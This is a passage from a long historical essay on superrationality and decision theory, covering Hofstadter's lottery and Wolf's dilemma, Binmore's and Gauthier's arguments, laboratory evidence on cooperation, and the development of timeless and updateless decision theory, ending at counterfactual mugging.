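In September he explained what superrational readers should have done, assuming that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. A second entry halves the prize, whereas a second telegram in the Platonia dilemma destroys it, so each reader's chance of entering should be somewhat higher than one in 10,000. Each should have rolled a die with about 6,667 sides and submitted a single entry if a particular face came up. On average, 1.5 entries would have arrived, with a 22 percent chance of none and an expected prize of nearly $520,000.

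Hofstadter received more than 2,000 postcards and letters. He counted 1,133 requests for one entry, 33 for a million, 9 for a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) and 14 for a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros). Some readers covered their postcards with nines or factorial signs. A few used definitions from mathematical logic to specify numbers so large that he could not tell which was the largest. The prize was practically zero, as he had expected, and he never found out who had won it.

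Hofstadter refused to count the people who had asked for one entry as cooperators. If they had been the only entrants, the prize would have been about $880. Cooperating meant rolling the die and, almost always, staying out. A few readers wrote to say they had done this.

The lottery's rules encourage selfish players to outbid each other. If the other entries total M, a player who enters n times can expect to win 1,000,000n/(n + M)² dollars. This is highest when n equals M, so each player does best by entering as many times as all the others combined, which three or more players cannot all do.

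Selfishness does not explain the largest numbers, though. Someone who enters a million times cannot win more than a dollar, even if nobody else enters. The readers who wrote down a googolplex cannot have been after the money, and Hofstadter described their behavior as a race for first place. In the game he gave his friends, he had asked them to ignore who came first and maximize their own winnings, so the lottery is weak evidence about how people reason in that game.

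### Wolf's dilemma and reverberant doubt

Bob Wolf, a mathematician who specialized in logic, argued that the letter's game had no rational solution. Nobody could know what the others would do, so he would defect because that was his best option. Hofstadter objected that Wolf was using logic to reach an answer after denying that logic gave one. Wolf might have replied that dominance does not require predicting the others' moves. The argument ended in a stalemate, but during it Wolf invented a game of his own.

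In one thought experiment, twenty people from the same high school class sit in separate cubicles, each facing a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter would refrain without hesitation, while Wolf would push even if the other players were all logicians.

Neither option dominates in this game, since refraining pays more if the other nineteen refrain and pushing pays more if any of them pushes. A causal decision theorist should refrain if she thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that all the others will. If the others decide independently, each must be about 89 percent likely to refrain for that chance to reach 10 percent.

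Hofstadter described how players who are alike might reason their way into losing the $1,000. At first a player thinks that everyone will obviously refrain. Then she realizes that one of the twenty might waver, which makes her waver slightly too. But if she is wavering, the others probably are as well, and one of twenty wavering people is quite likely to push. Her doubt grows, she infers that theirs has also grown, and in the end they all push. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and suspected that clever people would succumb to it faster than slow ones.

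He also imagined a deadlier version, in which anyone who pushes has a 10 percent chance of dying and each of the N people who refrain has a 1 in N² chance. If all twenty refrain, each has a 1 in 400 chance of dying. If only three refrain, each has a 1 in 9 chance and would have been safer pushing.

In the letter's game, Hofstadter had treated the players' similarity as a reason for them to trust one another. In Wolf's dilemma, similarity can also magnify a small doubt, because a player who has one can expect the others to have it too. The superrational choice is still to refrain, since $1,000 for everyone is better than $100 for everyone. But a player who refrains has to be fairly sure that all nineteen others will too, and nothing in the definition of superrationality helps her judge how sure she should be.

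### What the columns left undefined

Hofstadter's friends heard his argument but still defended defection. The logician Raymond Smullyan insisted that he would defect even against his own clone. In the 1985 postscript to the September column, Hofstadter wondered whether his own confidence might be self-supporting, like a belief in the sentence "This sentence is true", which one can consistently regard as either true or false. The premise that rational players decide alike is consistent with all of them defecting as well as with all of them cooperating. He allowed that settling the matter might take a new axiom.

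Hofstadter guessed that civilizations that treated cooperation as an axiom would survive and those that treated defection as one would perish. If so, people have a reason to want to belong to a cooperative civilization, but a member may still gain by defecting. The biologist Garrett Hardin, whom he quoted, had argued that conscience eliminates itself within a population, because people who limit their families for the common good have fewer descendants than those who do not.

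Superrationality also has no rule for players in different positions. As Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, points out, Hofstadter's procedure applies only to symmetric games. The players look along the diagonal of the payoff table, where everyone makes the same move, and select the best outcome on it. Tohmé and Viglizzo turn this into a definition. An action a* is "superrationally justifiable" if, for every player i and every available action a:

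πᵢ(a*, …, a*) ≥ πᵢ(a, …, a)

Here πᵢ is the payoff to player i. A symmetric game always has such an action, because players who all do the same thing get the same payoff.

Other games may have no superrational solution. Tohmé and Viglizzo give the example of the Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. Each gets 2 if they meet at her own favorite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and nothing if they go to different places. Neither action is best for both players. Having both choose boxing with the same probability does not help, because one player wants that probability to be 1 and the other wants it to be 0.

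It is also unclear what counts as making the same move. If the options are "go to my favorite" and "go to the other person's favorite", the game becomes symmetric, but two people who make the same move never meet. The best they can do is each toss a separate coin to decide, which is worth 0.75 to each on average, less than either would get by meeting at the place she likes less. The superrational answer thus depends on how the options are described, and Hofstadter gives no guidance on this in the columns.

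Hofstadter's argument also doesn't account for partial similarity. In September he extended it to voting, saving water in a drought and the arms race. He wrote that anyone who knows she is typical must act as if her actions would be multiplied many times over. But citizens resemble one another as voters in different towns do, much less closely than two students doing the same sum.

In the letter's game, whether a player should cooperate depends on how many of the nineteen others reason as she does. If the rest always defect, she should cooperate only when more than a third of the others reason like her, which means at least seven. Each of the six actual cooperators had only five fellow cooperators. A player would need to estimate how many others reason like her before deciding, but Hofstadter's definition covers only groups in which everyone is superrational.

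Finally, the columns do not settle the disputed step of the symmetry argument, which depends on what "if I chose otherwise" means. The example of the corrected sum explains how a player's beliefs about sealed answers can change as she thinks, but not which facts she should hold fixed when she imagines giving an answer that her reasoning will not produce.

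## Objections from game theory and evidence on how people reason, 1984–2009

Most game theorists thought it obvious that a player who imagines choosing differently should hold the other player's move fixed. Ken Binmore defended this view at length in *Playing Fair* (1994) and called the symmetry argument the "fallacy of the twins". The philosopher David Gauthier had already looked for another basis for cooperation, in character traits that other people can detect. Meanwhile, psychologists were testing whether people treat their own choices as evidence about other people's.

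### The fallacy of the twins

Binmore's objection, which he condensed to a page in *Game Theory* (Binmore, 2007), runs as follows.

1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players choose independently.
2. Both are rational, and only one of the two moves is rational, so Column will make that move.
3. If Row made the other move, she would be irrational, but Column would still be rational and would still make the rational move.
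4. The two moves will in fact match, but they would not match if Row changed hers.
5. Row should therefore hold Column's move fixed, and then defection dominates.

Binmore accepts the symmetry argument for identical twins whose genes fix their behavior. Such twins must make the same move, and if the question is which move best helps their genes spread, the answer is cooperation. But he thinks this game has only one player, so the argument correctly analyzes a game other than the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks a looser correlation does not help either, because players whose choices are correlated at all are not choosing independently and so are not playing the prisoner's dilemma.

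Binmore makes a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, whose assumptions he thinks contradict each other. The agent must move after the predictor, the predictor must know her choice, and she must have more than one option. In his view, the predictor can know her choice only by seeing it, but then she has moved first and taking both boxes no longer dominates. An imperfect predictor removes the contradiction, but then, according to Binmore, taking both boxes is the dominant choice. He was no less critical in *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore, 2015), where he called the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma trivial and asked why some scholars felt such a need to deny the obvious.

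### Two runs of one procedure

The best reply to Binmore concerns the third step of his objection. Suppose the players are two copies of one program with identical inputs, as in Carlsmith's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. If Row cooperates and her copy defects, either a machine has malfunctioned or the programs were never the same. Row is wondering what her reasoning should conclude, not what would happen if her machine broke down, and her copy's reasoning will reach the same conclusion as hers.

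Binmore can say that this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but that settles only what to call the game. If his proof that defection is rational covers only independent players, it doesn't show what a copy should do. If two runs of one program count as one player, as genetic twins do in his treatment, they should cooperate. The charge that Newcomb's problem is contradictory has a similar answer. A predictor with a copy of the agent's program can run it early and learn the result without seeing her choose. She still has two options, in the sense that she has not yet worked out which one she will take.

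The reply assumes that the players share a procedure and its inputs, which is a much stronger assumption than the symmetry argument's premise that both are rational. The third step of Binmore's objection, that Row could easily have changed her mind while Column did not change his, is often true of real people.

It also assumes that Row should evaluate her options by varying the output of the procedure everywhere at once. A causal decision theorist can agree that two runs of the procedure never differ and still refuse to evaluate options this way. On David Lewis's account of such conditionals, supposing that someone had acted differently can involve a tiny local violation of the laws of nature, a "small miracle", that leaves distant events unchanged. The copy's choice is a distant event, so if both players in fact defect, the copy still defects when we suppose that Row had cooperated. The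 two sides disagree about which impossible or miraculous situation is relevant to a decision, and the fact that the copies must match does not resolve this.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Cooperation has a different justification if other people can tell what a player is like. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that decision theorists now call Parfit's hitchhiker. A man's car breaks down in the desert. He stops the only other driver in the area and promises her a large reward for taking him home, where he keeps his money. He never does what is worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. He knows that he won't pay once he is home, because he will gain nothing by it. The driver can tell that he won't pay, so she leaves him in the desert.

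A man who kept such promises would have been rescued. But once he is home, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends not paying, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends not paying, because he already knows he was rescued and paying would give him no further evidence of it. A driver who foresaw that he would not pay would have left him in the desert.

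Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself the sort of person who acts irrationally. On this view, the hitchhiker should become a promise keeper if he can, although paying would still be irrational. Gauthier thought that if the disposition is rational, acting on it is rational too.

### Constrained maximization

Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational for people who care only about their own interests to accept moral constraints on how they pursue them. He compared two types of player. A straightforward maximizer always makes the move that is best for her given what she expects others to do, so she defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she believes to be constrained maximizers too, provided she expects to do better that way than if everyone defected. Otherwise, such as when she expects to be exploited,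 she defects.

Whether a constrained maximizer benefits from her disposition depends on how well people recognize each other's dispositions. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them who meet recognize each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer mistakes him for another constrained maximizer, while he recognizes her disposition and exploits her. Every other meeting ends in mutual defection.

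With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each type starts from the 1 that mutual defection brings. Successful cooperation adds 2, being exploited subtracts 1, and exploiting someone adds 4. The expected payoffs are:

- Constrained maximizer: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- Straightforward maximizer: 1 + 4rq

The constrained maximizer does better when:

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

If half the population is constrained, r is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 2.5, so recognition must be more than 2.5 times as frequent as exploitation for constrained maximizers to do better. For example, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximizers average 1.7 and straightforward ones 1.4. If q rises to 0.4, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, and straightforward maximizers do better.

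The requirement is stricter when constrained maximizers are rare, because most of the people they meet are potential exploiters. If they make up a tenth of the population, recognition has to be more than 6.5 times as frequent as exploitation. If nearly everyone is constrained, recognition still has to be more than twice as frequent as exploitation.

Gauthier's argument is causal. A player's disposition affects her manner and reputation, these affect what her partner believes about her, and his belief affects his move. Someone who accepts CDT and could choose her disposition in advance would choose the constrained one whenever the inequality held. The players don't have to reason alike, and one could be a person and the other a firm. But if nobody could read anyone else, p and q would both be zero and both types would average 1, however similar their minds. The argument therefore doesn't apply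 to the twin in a distant room, who receives no sign of what the player is like.

### Can people read each other's dispositions?

Binmore called this approach the "transparent disposition fallacy". To show what it proves, he imagined a "Film Star Game" in which players choose a visible character. CLINT cooperates only with another CLINT, and JOHN always defects. Two CLINTs get 3 each, and any other pair gets 1 each, so choosing CLINT is never worse and sometimes better. Binmore accepted this result but pointed out that it concerns the choice of a character and doesn't show that cooperation is rational in the prisoner's dilemma, where nobody has made a binding commitment.

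Binmore doubted that real people are in the Film Star Game anyway, since they would need the willpower to bind themselves and others would need to see that they had done so. In *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore, 2006), he remarked that any newspaper has plenty of stories of successful deceit. This objection is less damaging than he suggests, because Gauthier needs people to be only "translucent", meaning that others read them correctly more often than chance would allow. Gauthier's argument depends on the ratio of p to q, and stories of deceit are evidence that q is above zero but don't show that it is too high. A more serious problem is that exploiters gain by learning to look trustworthy, which would raise q over time.

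The objection about commitment is harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why a player should expect her partner to carry out a visible intention when the partner would gain by ignoring it. Gauthier's answer depends on his claim that an act is rational if it carries out a disposition that was rational to have. Binmore and most economists judge the act by its own consequences, so they think a constrained maximizer should defect once she can no longer influence her partner's move. A computer program that other programs can read does not raise this difficulty, because it runs as written.

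### Acting for the sake of good news

Binmore also found the twins fallacy in the claim that every vote counts. He imagined an election with a million voters, 5 percent of them undecided, and an expected margin of 500 votes. By his calculation, if such an election took place every four years, one person's vote would decide it about once in 8,000 years. Some people reply that a voter should count the votes of everyone who thinks as she does. If there are 10,000 such people, they could often swing the result. Binmore answered that they will vote or stay at home regardless of what she does.

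Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people treat their own choices as evidence of what like-minded people will do. They asked students to imagine an election between two parties with equal numbers of supporters, plus a large group of unattached voters. Some students read a theory that the unattached voters would decide the result. Others read a theory that it would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. A single vote had the same effect under both theories, but under the turnout theory a supporter's decision to vote was also a sign that like-minded people would vote. Students who read the turnout theory were more willing to vote, an effect Quattrone and Tversky called the "voter's illusion".

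Their other experiment resembled the chewing-gum case. Thirty-eight students held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear, exercised, and then repeated the test. Before the second attempt, the experimenters told them that people have one of two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer life. Some heard that people with the healthier type tolerate cold better after exercise, others that they tolerate it worse. Twenty-seven of the 38 changed their times in the direction that would indicate a healthy heart, although their times could not affect their hearts. Only nine admitted trying to change. Most of those who denied it concluded that they had the healthier type, while most of those who admitted it did not.

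In both results, people acted on a correlation, but a defender of superrationality would approve only of the voting, because like-minded voters may decide by similar reasoning, while a heart does not reason. Since the students followed the correlation in both cases, their willingness to vote is weak evidence that they had noticed anything special about shared reasoning.

The denials suggest that the students in the cold-water experiment needed to avoid noticing what they were doing. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, explained this by the difference between observing an action and intervening to produce it. Someone who deliberately keeps her arm in the water learns little about her heart, but if the situation is vague enough, she can treat the result as an observation. They tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task and concluded that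 self-deception requires such vagueness.

### When the other player's move is unknown

*Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) provides the most direct evidence on the prisoner's dilemma. Eighty Princeton students played a series of games on a computer, supposedly against a different student each time. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator 25. Students usually chose without knowing the other player's move, but in some rounds the computer revealed it before they chose.

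When players knew that the other player had defected, 3 percent cooperated. When they knew that the other player had cooperated, 16 percent did, and when they didn't know, 37 percent did. Shu Li and John Taplin in 2002, and Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues in 2006, ran similar experiments and found the same ordering, though the effect was much smaller in Li and Taplin's.

| Percentage cooperating | Other has defected | Other has cooperated | Other's move unknown |
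|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3 | 16 | 37 |
| Li and Taplin | 17 | 34 | 40 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9 | 16 | 34 |

Many of Shafir and Tversky's students thus violated what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would prefer an option if she knew an event had occurred, and also if she knew it had not, should prefer it when she doesn't know. EDT permits this pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. Row's choice may be evidence about Column's move until she learns what that move is, but after that it no longer is, and she should defect. With these payoffs, an evidential reasoner should cooperate if the chance that both players make the same choice is above 57 percent. A player could infer a two-thirds chance from her own choice alone, which is enough to justify cooperating here, though it was too low in Hofstadter's letter to twenty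 friends.

Shafir and Tversky did not think the students had worked this out. They suggested that people who don't know the other player's move fail to think through each possibility, and so don't see that defection is better either way. They also described "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without really believing they can. In a version of Newcomb's problem with $20 in one box and either $250 or nothing in the other, about two thirds of their subjects took only the uncertain box.

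Some evidence supports the explanation that people fail to think the possibilities through. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, found violations of the sure-thing principle where nobody else's choice was involved. They asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Over half would buy it if they had passed, and over half if they had failed. Before they knew the result, only about a third would buy it, and most preferred to pay $5 to postpone the decision. A student who has passed wants to celebrate and one who has failed wants consolation, but one who doesn't know has no clear reason to go. Similarity cannot explain this result, so it need not explain the one in the prisoner's dilemma either.

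These students would also have scored lower by cooperating. Against opponents who cooperated 37 percent of the time, a cooperator would have averaged 43.5 points and a defector about 50. An evidential reasoner who knew the 37 percent rate would have treated her own choice as very weak evidence about a stranger's and would have defected.

### Perceived similarity

In 2009 Ilan Fischer, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, published a theory with similarity as its main variable, which he called subjective expected relative similarity. In this theory, a player estimates the probability that the other player will make the same move as she does, and cooperates if that probability is above a threshold set by the payoffs. The threshold is the same as EDT's, and equals 5/7 when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fischer offered the rule both as a prediction and as advice.

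In one experiment with 215 undergraduates, he varied the payoffs and how similar the students believed their partners to be. The percentages that cooperated were:

| Threshold | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 33 | 59 |
| 0.80 | 25 | 34 |

Students cooperated more when their partners seemed similar to them and when the threshold was lower. *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas*, a University of Delaware thesis, notes that the theory also predicts an interaction between the two, and similarity did have a larger effect at the lower threshold.

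These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the students were estimating the chance of a match. People may like or trust partners who resemble them, and cooperate for that reason. Studies of twins raise the same doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that twins cooperate more often than strangers, but that nothing suggests they do so because they reason from symmetry. Affection would be enough to explain the difference. In 2013 Fischer and colleagues extended the theory to repeated games with a program that estimates similarity from past moves. It did well in simulated populations, but in a repeated game one player's cooperation can cause the other's, so the result has no bearing on a single game between twins.

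Because Fischer's rule gives the same advice as EDT, Lewis's and Binmore's objections apply to it in full.

### Experience and habit

Binmore has another explanation for why people cooperate in laboratories. He thinks beginners bring habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people repeatedly and defectors suffer for it. In *Why do people cooperate?*, he reports that somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, but the rate falls as they gain experience, even with a new partner each time. In the many experiments in which people can contribute to a common fund, about 90 percent end up giving nothing. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a common-fund game among the Orma, an East African people, her assistants at once recognized it as *harambee*, the local practice of collecting money for projects such as schools. Villagers enforce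 contributions to those collections, and the players gave generously although the game had no penalties.

This fits the decline in cooperation better than the idea that most people are superrational. But it doesn't refute the evidential argument, because an evidential reasoner would also stop cooperating once she found that strangers often didn't match her choice. The experiments tested people who were at most loosely alike, and EDT and CDT agree that such players should usually defect.

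Economists can model players who act as though their choices affected other people's without deciding whether those players are right. In *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking*, Daley and Sadowski (2014) modeled players who behave as if their expectations about their opponents vary with their own choices, and used the model to explain behavior in several well-known games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The published version, *Magical thinking* (2017), proves which patterns of behavior are consistent with the model and shows that an observer can recover its parameters from the players' choices.

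## How timeless decision theory came about, 2001–2010

Economists can describe how people play games without deciding whether it is rational to act as though one's choice affected other people's, but someone who writes a program to make decisions has to settle the question, because the program needs a rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky came to decision theory from the programming side. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2001 he wrote about how to design the goals of a superintelligent machine. He expected such a machine to improve itself by rewriting its own code.

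Puzzles that seem far-fetched for people are realistic for programs. An owner can run the same code on two computers, which makes the twin prisoner's dilemma a practical problem. Anyone with a copy of the code can run it in advance to see what it will do, which is how Newcomb's predictor might work. A program that can edit its own code can also replace its decision rule.

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would commit to taking only one box if she had the chance before the predictor examined her. A program can make that commitment by rewriting its own code, so a program that followed CDT would choose to replace it. Yudkowsky wanted a rule that a program would have no reason to replace, a property he called reflective consistency.

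CDT would have the program rewrite itself to take one box only when the prediction comes after the rewriting. If the predictor examined the code yesterday, nothing the program does today can affect what is in the boxes, so it has no reason to give up the extra thousand and would still take both. A causal theorist can accept this, since following a correct rule might sometimes mean replacing it, much as Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself irrational. An engineer building the program would still need to know what decision rule it will end up with.

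### Drescher's *Good and Real*

Gary Drescher, another artificial intelligence researcher, reached similar conclusions independently. His book *Good and Real*, which MIT Press published in May 2006, asks how choice and ethics fit into a universe governed by fixed physical laws. Drescher argued that a deterministic machine really chooses if it works out what would follow from each available action and acts on the result. He counted an action as a means to a goal when the goal would come about if the machine took that action. Usually the action causes the goal, but he argued that some means–end links are not causal and that an agent should act on those too.

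One of Drescher's cases is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts in the million only after forecasting that the agent will take that box alone whether it looks full or empty, and 1 percent of the forecasts are wrong. An agent who already sees the million learns nothing more about whether it is there by choosing, so evidential decision theory (EDT), like CDT, recommends taking the thousand as well. Drescher thought the agent should leave the thousand. Agents who always take just the one box average $990,000, while agents who always take both average $11,000.

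Drescher derived cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in the same way. If both players reason alike, one player's cooperation is a means to the other's, although it does not cause it. He built an account of ethics on such links, in which an agent has a reason to treat others as she would want them to treat her, even if they can never repay her. His argument depends on which statements of the form "if I did this, that would happen" one accepts, and Lewis and Davis had disagreed about that.

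A few other people had similar ideas around this time. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists a 2002 mailing-list message by Hal Finney and a 2006 one by Wei Dai, who later proposed updateless decision theory. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote on a blog about a procedure devised by Joshua Von Korff. An agent following it takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking version of the chewing-gum case, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT produces.

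### The shelved theory

On January 31, 2008, Yudkowsky published *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which he and the economist Robin Hanson contributed. He had already worked out a theory by then, though he did not say what year he had started. He wrote that he had tried to write it up but shelved it when it started to become a small book, because he had a more important book to write. He said he would return to it only if someone would accept it as a PhD thesis.

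He explained why he had wanted a theory, but not the theory itself. He thought that rational agents should "win", meaning do well by their own goals, selfish or not. If a method of reasoning predictably leaves its users worse off because of what they choose, they should change the method. He wrote that it was easy to find arguments for taking one box, but hard to find mathematics that recommended one-boxing without giving absurd results elsewhere.

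Yudkowsky criticized a passage by the philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT. In Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, Rachel takes the extra thousand and Irene, who refuses it, gets the million. Rachel admits she wishes she were more like Irene, but denies that this makes refusing rational. She says she envies Irene's options, since Irene had a million available and she never did. Yudkowsky answered that Irene had those options only because of what she would choose, and Rachel was free to choose the same. He proposed that a rational person should never envy someone else's "mere choices".

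This reply does not refute Joyce's distinction. When Rachel decides, her account is already empty, and refusing the thousand would leave her with nothing. The principle about envy makes sense for assessing a way of choosing, including its effect on predictors, but it does not show that each act should be assessed that way. Yudkowsky conceded that the post was not a knockdown criticism of CDT.

"The True Prisoner's Dilemma" followed on September 3, 2008. Yudkowsky thought the usual story about two prisoners made cooperation too easy to accept, because readers sympathize with both. He replaced one player with a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. The other player is humanity, and four billion people have a fatal disease. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and gives the machine two paperclips, while mutual defection saves one billion and gives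 it one. If only the humans defect, they save three billion and the machine gets nothing. If only the machine defects, it gets three paperclips and nobody is saved.

The example rules out the explanations of cooperation that made the laboratory results hard to interpret, such as affection, fairness and a wish to look decent. It also makes the symmetry harder to believe, because players with such different goals might not reason alike.

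### The summer of 2009

In February 2009 Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong, using his old blog posts as its first material. Members were soon referring to "timeless decision theory" (TDT), although he had not published it. In July he posted a list of problems that the theory could not solve, after a participant in the institute's summer program asked for research that someone else could take on. Readers objected that they could not extend a theory they had not seen. One compared this to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity. Another told him that he would have to ask for a PhD because nobody was going to offer him one.

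On August 13, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He began by remarking that there seemed to be "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing TDT soon. Dai then combined ideas from the forum with some of his own, and his proposal became updateless decision theory. In the comments, a reader complained that people were discussing TDT "as though it refers to something real" and asked what they thought they were talking about.

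Yudkowsky published a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, six days after Dai's post. He opened it with another complaint from Dai, who asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty (uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation), since this would have saved people a lot of guessing. The summary's one-sentence version of the theory is that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements, wherever that computation runs. Yudkowsky estimated that this solved 95 percent of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He listed what he was leaving out, including most of the worked examples and the full argument for reflective consistency, and doubted that writing the book was the best use of his time.

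### What Yudkowsky took from others

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* names two bodies of work needed to reconstruct the theory. One is the philosophical debate about Newcomb's problem, for which Yudkowsky recommended the collection *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation* and a thesis by Marion Ledwig. This debate supplied the test cases, including those where CDT or EDT seems to go wrong. The other is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Pearl draws causal relations as arrows between variables and finds the effect of an intervention by cutting the arrows leading into the variable being changed. Yudkowsky kept this procedure but applied it to the output of a computation instead of a physical act.

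The summary does not mention Hofstadter. But Yudkowsky wrote in the abstract of the 2010 report that TDT "formalizes" superrationality, and in 2012 he called Hofstadter's idea an informal forerunner of his own. He added that people who believed in cooperation but could not formalize the reason for it had not invented TDT early. In *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, gwern (2012) suggested that the 1983 columns may have been Yudkowsky's main and original inspiration.

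Hofstadter had argued before Yudkowsky that agents who reason alike should cooperate, and had compared their reasoning to arithmetic, but his columns contain nothing like Pearl's diagrams or a program that rewrites itself. He coined the term "superrationality" for this kind of reasoning, whereas Yudkowsky criticized philosophers for letting "rational" agents defect and then inventing a separate "social rationality" to explain cooperation.

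### The 2010 report

The complaints continued after the summary appeared. In a later exchange on the forum, a critic told Yudkowsky that an unwritten theory might as well not exist. Yudkowsky replied that he had explained TDT well enough for Dai and some others to understand it. Dai answered that he understood it intuitively and had found research ideas in it, but did not have enough detail to look for flaws. He pointed out that anyone who tried to reconstruct the theory and got stuck could not tell whether the mistake was their own or Yudkowsky's.

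Yudkowsky then explained that he could write the decision rule as an equation, but that he had not finished formalizing one part of it. He could also describe how to add logical uncertainty to Pearl's diagrams, but not with Pearl's precision. He refused to add Greek letters to make the theory look more complete, which he thought causal decision theorists had done with theirs. So the delay came from gaps in the theory as well as slow writing.

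The long version, *Timeless Decision Theory*, ran to more than a hundred pages. It reached forum readers in September 2010, and the Singularity Institute published it as a report. Yudkowsky cited Drescher's book in a footnote for one of several other decision theories in the literature. He argued that an EDT or CDT agent able to modify itself would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems.

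Forum readers liked the prose more than the mathematics. One praised its explanations of difficult points but found no formal advance on what the forum already knew. Another skipped ahead to the section on the decision procedure and found that Yudkowsky had put off the formal algorithm until later. The manuscript ended before he got to it. A revised copy had a full list of references but still no algorithm, and one reader complained that it also lacked the treatment of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma promised in the abstract.

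### Publishing on a forum

The forum made criticism fast. Dai's post came out 24 days after Yudkowsky's list of unsolved problems, and Yudkowsky's summary followed six days later. According to Rice's timeline, Drescher proposed his own variant in the comments the next day. In the comments on the summary, a reader described a game in which a TDT agent would do better to send a CDT agent in its place, and Yudkowsky agreed that it touched on a problem he had left open. By April 2010 Drescher was sending new problems to a private mailing list on decision theory. Dai later defended this way of working, arguing that peer review takes a lot of effort and may not bring a paper to the people most able to build on it.

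The report came out more than two and a half years after the post in which Yudkowsky described the theory as worked out, and it was still incomplete.

The forum also brought the theory to readers whom journals would not have reached. In March 2011 a member published a post called "How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT". When gwern transcribed Hofstadter's columns in 2012, one reader wrote that the columns finally explained the reasoning in a chapter of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Another called the first column by far the best introduction to TDT-like reasoning, which suggests that Yudkowsky's own account had not served newcomers well.

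Whether an argument applies may depend on how many people share it. In a comment on gwern's post, one member wrote that he would have defected in Hofstadter's game, because hardly any of the twenty friends reasoned as he did, but that he might cooperate with LessWrong veterans. Caspar Oesterheld replied that someone who had never seen such problems should be more willing to cooperate, because her own decision would be her only evidence about the others and so would tell her a lot. He added that players who have read surveys and experiments learn less from their own decision.

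Forum readers knew less about academic work on the same questions. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, listed scholarly precedents for Yudkowsky's writing in *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012). In the discussion that followed, he wrote that people had discussed TDT for years, but nobody seemed to have noticed related work by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn until that summer.

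Academic philosophers had little reason to read an unfinished report from an institute outside the universities. The most direct evidence of how they viewed the work comes from later, when Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper on functional decision theory to a philosophy journal. One of the referees, Wolfgang Schwarz, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), partly to explain why the theory had trouble gaining acceptance in academic philosophy. He admired many of Yudkowsky's posts but had always struggled with his writing on decision theory. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, was not correctly placed in the existing literature and lacked coherent arguments for its main claims.

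Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong, but he did not count that against publication and recommended that the authors revise and resubmit the paper. The editors rejected it because it had already been revised once. His report suggests that where the work had appeared was not the only reason philosophers resisted it. He complained that the authors did not explain how to reason from the supposition that a fixed computation gives a different output. Yudkowsky had been unable to formalize this part of TDT in 2009.

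## Updateless decision theory and the problems TDT left open

Yudkowsky had not settled how an agent should treat what she already knows when she imagines her computation giving a different output. If she has seen that a box is full or that a coin came up tails, she can hold that fact fixed, or she can evaluate her options as she would have before she saw it. The two methods lead to different choices in some problems. An agent following Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) uses the second method.

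### Counterfactual mugging

Yudkowsky's July 2009 list of unsolved problems linked to a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had published on the forum in March. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), an honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, then asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails. She had never heard of the game before and will never meet Omega again.

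Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse: $0

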